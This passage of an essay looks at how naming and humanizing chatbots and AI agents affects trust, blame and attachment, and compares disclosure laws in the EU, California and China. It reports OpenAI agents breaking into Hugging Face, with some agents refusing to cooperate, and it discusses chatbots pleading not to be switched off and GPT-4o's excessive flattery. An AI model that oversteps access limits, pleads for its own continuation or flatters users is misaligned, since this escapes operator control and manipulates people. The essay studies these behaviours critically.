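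Before withdrawing GPT-4o for good, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates its appeal, because by then only paying users had access to it, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a great many people. The share who were deeply attached may have been tiny, and a survey of ordinary users could easily miss them. This may be why experiments find little effect on average while reporters readily find people whose lives a chatbot has changed.

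### One name for many copies and versions

It is often unclear which individual a chatbot's name refers to. When a bomb-disposal team named its robot Danielle, the name referred to one physical machine, and everyone knew what was gone when a bomb destroyed it. A chatbot has no body to identify it this way. The same model can hold a huge number of conversations at once, and a company can replace the model overnight and keep the name.

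The names in the three cases refer to different kinds of thing. Big sis Billie was a character Meta offered to the public, so Billie could have been inviting several people to visit at the same moment. Sarai was Chail's alone but ran on the same software as other people's companions. GPT-4o was a model behind many characters, and its name covered several versions because OpenAI updated it repeatedly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one update because it made GPT-4o flatter people too much. Some users who asked for the old GPT-4o back may have been thinking of different versions.

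Suppose a man calls his assistant Leo. Leo's replies depend on a model, the company's instructions and a stored record of what the man has told it. If the company replaces only the model, Leo can still name the man's dog but may write differently and make different mistakes. If the company deletes only the record, Leo writes as before but can no longer name the dog. The man might feel that Leo was gone in either case. The GPT-4o protests suggest that many people care about how a chatbot writes, because some users felt they had lost a companion even though ChatGPT could still draw on what they had told it.

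A name can also make people trust a chatbot for the wrong reasons. If Leo has given the man good advice about medicines for six months, it is sensible for him to rely on it. After a change of model, that record is much weaker evidence that the advice will be good, and he can't tell from the name that anything has changed. The new model may well be better, but he has not yet used it enough to know.

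Different names can be just as misleading. Suppose the man asks Leo about a dose and then checks with his wife's assistant, Iris. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if Leo and Iris run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and both could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is right, although it would feel like a second opinion. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Alex, its equivalents in other countries and the unnamed robot were all the same model.

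It is also hard to say who is responsible for what a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot named Leo gives bad advice on Monday and apologizes on Friday, the apology may come from a different version with no record of Monday's conversation. A person's apology matters partly because the same person can act differently next time. Only the company behind Leo is reliably the same on both days, and the company can fix the fault.

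Researchers could find out what people are attached to by changing a chatbot's name and model separately. They could give regular users of a companion chatbot a new model under the old name, or the old model under a new name, and track whether users noticed and whether their trust and reliance changed. If users kept relying on a chatbot with the old name after its advice got worse, that would be much stronger evidence of overtrust than a higher questionnaire score after four minutes of conversation.

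## What can designers, employers and lawmakers do?

Designers can stop chatbots from begging, employers can find out where an agent goes wrong and give someone time to check it, and lawmakers can make companies tell people when they are talking to a machine. These measures seem sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they help people rely on a machine when they should and not when they shouldn't. Replacing a personal name with a job description is probably the easiest change, but there isn't much evidence that it helps either.

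### Should people anthropomorphize AI at all?

In *Who's Johnny?*, Darling (2015) suggests using the way a robot is introduced to encourage or discourage anthropomorphism, depending on what the robot is for. A humanlike introduction suits a social robot, which works better if people respond to it socially. It can get in the way when the robot is a tool, such as a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers must be willing to lose.

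The distinction is reasonable and fits the German survey in which people trusted a functional factory robot more than a humanlike one. The remedy is less convincing because it relies on the experiment with Frank, in which people hesitated just as long over a toy whose story gave it no name. In the pooled studies, framing alone had an average effect of only 0.054, so an introduction is unlikely to stop soldiers growing fond of a robot they have worked with for months.

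In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, warns that people will believe so strongly in AI's consciousness that they will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He considers the debate about whether AI can be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is enough to cause trouble. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI should only ever present itself as AI and shouldn't claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want a life of its own.

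The best evidence for Suleyman's proposal is that nearly a third of people left the robot Nao on when it begged them to, while hardly anyone did when it stayed silent. There is much less evidence that seeming conscious makes a machine more persuasive in general, since people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. But Suleyman's main concern is political, and these experiments didn't test whether people would campaign for an AI. Some people did protest to keep GPT-4o, but demanding citizenship for a chatbot would go much further.

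In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks people should treat AI agents as more like humans, because this helps to predict what they will do. His main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goedecke, some agents planned while others carried out the plans, some sacrificed themselves for the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Thinking of agents as roughly human avoids the need for a new explanation of each behaviour, which someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs would need.

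Goedecke isn't claiming the agents have feelings. People say a chess program is trying to protect its king, which explains its move better than saying it is multiplying numbers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

The Hugging Face example is weaker than it sounds, because Goedecke chose it after the event. A group of humans might also have reported the security hole and stopped there, which would have fitted his view equally well. The comparison with humans can also mislead, because agents might all make the same mistake as a result of being copies of one another, which human colleagues are not. The comparison may also make people overconfident in their understanding, as seems to have happened with the robot arm called Paul.

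A fair test would describe an agent's situation to two groups of people. One group would think of the agent as a person and the other as a program trained on human writing. Researchers would then count how often each group correctly predicted what the agent did next. The groups might not differ much. Goedecke says that anyone who expects a program to act like a human because it learned from human writing already agrees with him, so part of the dispute may be about words.

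### Predicting, trusting and blaming

These three positions conflict less than they seem to, because predicting what a machine will do is different from trusting it or holding it responsible. A dog owner may correctly predict that her dog will take the sausages on the table because it wants them. She doesn't trust the dog alone with them, and if it eats the neighbours' sausages, she has to pay for them.

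A finance manager might notice that an invoice agent "cuts corners" when a batch is late. Thinking of it this way could help her predict its mistakes and give her a reason to trust it less at the end of the month. If it pays the wrong supplier, her company still has to sort out the problem. Goedecke likewise argues that if overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, we could blame OpenAI without first arguing that the interns had no minds.

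Goedecke is right that a humanlike agent doesn't excuse its maker, but some people may still treat it as an excuse. In one of Joo's studies, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed the company less, though giving an AI a life story didn't reduce the company's blame when people rated each party separately.

Goedecke differs from Suleyman in thinking that nobody knows whether AI could be conscious, and that treating humanlike things purely as tools is a bad habit. Someone who agrees with Goedecke might object to training AI never to claim feelings, since this could hide evidence that it had them. Making agents seem less human might also leave their behaviour unchanged, if they behave like people because they learned from human writing. An agent that sounded like a machine but bargained and took sides like a person could be harder to predict than one that sounded human.

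### Do designers know what to change?

Technology workers seem to have had little guidance on how humanlike a product should be. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 30 American workers, including engineers, product managers and policy analysts. One engineer wondered how anybody could write guidelines for humanlike AI when being human is so hard to define. Another pointed out that guidelines for one version of a model may not apply to the next. A designer felt pressure from managers to provide humanlike output, even though the company had found that users didn't particularly want it.

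The focus groups met in October and November 2023, so companies may have better guidance now. Only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models, and the study can't show how common their problems were.

People in different jobs also noticed different dangers. The three policy analysts made 27 of the participants' 35 comments about fraud and abuse. The engineers were more concerned with accuracy. Díaz and colleagues note that engineers usually design the tests for AI systems, so a company could easily fail to test for a danger that its policy staff already know about.

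Díaz and colleagues also argue that a company can't directly remove anthropomorphism, because it happens in the user's mind. The company can only change particular features, and some of these cause problems even if nobody anthropomorphizes the product. A content manager in the study said that a chatbot's fluent answers made its errors harder to spot, which could happen to a reader who never thinks of the chatbot as a person. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that confusing humanlike design with people's perceptions leaves policymakers unsure whether to change the robot or inform its users.

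### Role labels and the word "I"

A hospital could stop calling its robot Rosa and go back to "the transport unit". Companies have their own reason to do something similar, since customers in the investment program experiment thought worse of the firm when the program that lost their money was called Charles. The evidence is mixed on whether a name makes people follow advice, and it is unclear whether a role label makes people check a machine's work more carefully. The ALEX-3 introduction changed much more than a name, and most managers still checked about as well as they did with a tool.

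A role label can cause overtrust too. Several people in the staged fire said the guide robot's sign made it seem more legitimate. People may assume a machine can do the job its label describes. Fewer drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Traffic Jam Assist" than with one called "Autopilot", so "invoice drafter" is probably a better label than "accounts manager".

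Removing the word "I" seems to achieve little, since it made no significant overall difference to trust in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues. Making a chatbot less warm and informal may have more effect, but mainly on how much people talk to it. That might help someone who stays up all night talking to a companion chatbot, but it probably won't stop people believing wrong answers.

Designers have a stronger case for removing pleas. A chatbot can help with a letter, or even be pleasant company, without saying that it is afraid of being deleted or that it will be lonely if the user goes to bed. Nao's plea came from a robot in a laboratory, so we can't assume that a chatbot's pleas would be equally effective, but most users would lose very little if chatbots stopped making them.

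### Reminders that it is a machine

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can help people who mistake it for one, but most people who grow attached to a chatbot probably know what it is, as most of GPT-4o's devoted users did. The notice at the start of Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with Big sis Billie soon scrolled out of sight, so repeated reminders might have helped him, especially if the chatbot couldn't contradict them.

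Saunderson found that knowing a machine has no feelings doesn't always stop people responding to its emotional appeals. Reminders do have some effect. They lowered trust in the chatbots' competence in *CompanionSim*, and disclosure lowered response rates among Chinese truck drivers. But neither study showed that reminders make people less dependent on a chatbot, and lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because the chatbot may have been right.

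The timing of reminders is largely guesswork. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use, while California requires one every three hours for children. A company could test the timing by randomly assigning adults different intervals, then comparing their chatbot use and loneliness several months later. Without such a trial, we can't rule out that reminders do harm. For example, a reminder might make someone feel worse if they are confiding in a chatbot because nobody else is awake.

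Reminders that a companion bot is a machine could appear only when a user seems to need one. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes an academic, Liu Xiaochun, who suggests telling users "This is a machine, not a real person" when they start to confuse the two. This would spare other users the interruptions, but the software would have to recognize confusion, and people who are joking or role-playing may sound confused.

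### Error rates

A general warning that a machine makes mistakes doesn't help people know when to check it. The robot in Holbrook's drone experiment gave such a warning, and people still often deferred to its random advice.

A stated error rate is more useful. Suppose an agent drafts 200 invoices a month and gets 3% of them wrong, which makes six errors. Checking an invoice costs $1 of somebody's time, and each error that gets through costs $50. Checking is worthwhile if:

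share of invoices with errors × share of errors the checker catches × cost of an error > cost of a check

A checker who caught every error would save 0.03 × 1 × $50 = $1.50 per invoice, so checking every invoice would be worthwhile. But the managers in the ALEX-3 experiment missed more than half of the errors. A checker who caught half would save only $0.75 per invoice, less than the cost of checking it.

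Now suppose the company knows that most of the errors are in foreign invoices:

| | Foreign invoices | Domestic invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Number per month | 40 | 160 |
| Error rate | 11% | 1% |
| Saving per check, if the checker catches half the errors | $2.75 | $0.25 |

The agent still makes six errors a month, but the company now knows to check only the foreign invoices. Knowing where errors occur can be more useful than knowing the overall rate. The company would also need to measure the rates again whenever it changed the model, even if the agent kept its name.

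Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a system's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it, but that this effect can change once people see how well the system performs. Their participants worked with a prediction model rather than a named colleague, so we don't know whether people would pay less attention to an error rate if the system were called Rosa. In the AAA driving study, training about a system's limits seemed to help, but the system's name changed too, so the training may not have been the only cause.

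### A person who answers for the agent

An employer can also name a human who answers for each agent's work. If an agent called Kevin keeps making mistakes with invoices, it would help to know who decided that Kevin could send them without a check. Naming that person might also discourage managers from treating an agent's work as somebody else's responsibility. This recommendation is plausible but untested. The ALEX-3 experiment measured whom managers held accountable, but it didn't compare agents with and without a named human owner.

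The owner risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they couldn't control. Someone who has to approve 200 invoices in an hour can't realistically answer for them.

To make the arrangement fair, the employer would have to give the owner enough time to check the work and the authority to stop the agent. The employer should also keep a record of what the owner knew when a mistake happened. The designers and managers who chose the agent should still answer for their own decisions.

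An employer could test this cheaply by randomly assigning named owners to some agents and not to others, planting a few errors in the agents' work, and counting how many errors people catch. It could also vary the owners' workload, since putting someone's name on a document may do little if they have no time to read it.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all have rules that require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, but only China's ban particular kinds of humanlike relationship. The main differences are:

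| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Applies to | AI that interacts directly with people | Companion chatbots | Public services offering sustained emotional interaction |
| Repeated reminders | None specified | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use |
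| Personal names | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limits on relationships | None | None | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must tell people this by the first interaction. Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that Article 50 took effect even though the EU has put penalties for high-risk AI on hold. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on these duties but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

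The EU's duty to disclose AI covers agents as well as companions, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). But it doesn't regulate names or personas, so a company in Europe can give an agent a human name, a birthday and a favourite football team, provided that people know it is AI. Another part of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which might apply to an extreme persona.

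California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. It must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must give the three-hourly reminders and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law refers to "anthropomorphic features" when it defines a companion chatbot, but it doesn't restrict them.

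China's rules go further. Companies may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. A chatbot may not flatter people so much that it damages their real relationships, and it must stop when a user asks to leave. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display a prominent notice that the content comes from AI. The two-hourly reminders only have to mention how long the person has been using the service.

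The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors applies to the relationship a chatbot simulates, whatever the chatbot is called. A chatbot called Leo can tell stories to a 12-year-old if a parent consents, but it can't pretend to be the child's brother. Parents must also be able to block particular characters.

The fines are modest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $15,000 for serious violations and $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. Authorities can also order a company to shut a service down, which probably threatens a large company more than a fine does.

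The rules have affected named chatbots more than their wording suggests. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's largest AI apps, had let users create named assistants and companions with fixed personalities. Both announced in early July they were withdrawing these features, and Tencent had already removed a similar one from its Yuanbao app. Qwen gave users less than a week's notice before disabling their humanlike agents.

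The measures allow companions for adults, so the companies may have withdrawn the features because that was easier than complying. Users protested about losing their chat histories. The rules were meant to protect people from becoming too attached to chatbots, but they contributed to some people losing one at short notice, much as GPT-4o's users did.

None of the three sets of rules would clearly have prevented what happened to Wongbandue. His chat opened with a notice, though a court might decide that a notice isn't clear if the chatbot then contradicts it. As an adult, he wouldn't have qualified for the reminders California requires every three hours. China's rules would have required further warnings if the company had noticed signs of dependence, but he may have been confused about who Billie was without being dependent.

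The rules also have little effect on how employers present AI to their own staff. An employer in Europe could introduce an agent as ALEX-3, "your AI employee", because staff would know from the introduction that it is AI. California excludes chatbots that companies use only for business operations. China excludes work assistants that don't offer sustained emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins thinks that services for a company's internal use probably fall outside China's rules too. Employers can therefore largely decide for themselves whether to put an agent on the organization chart and who checks its work.
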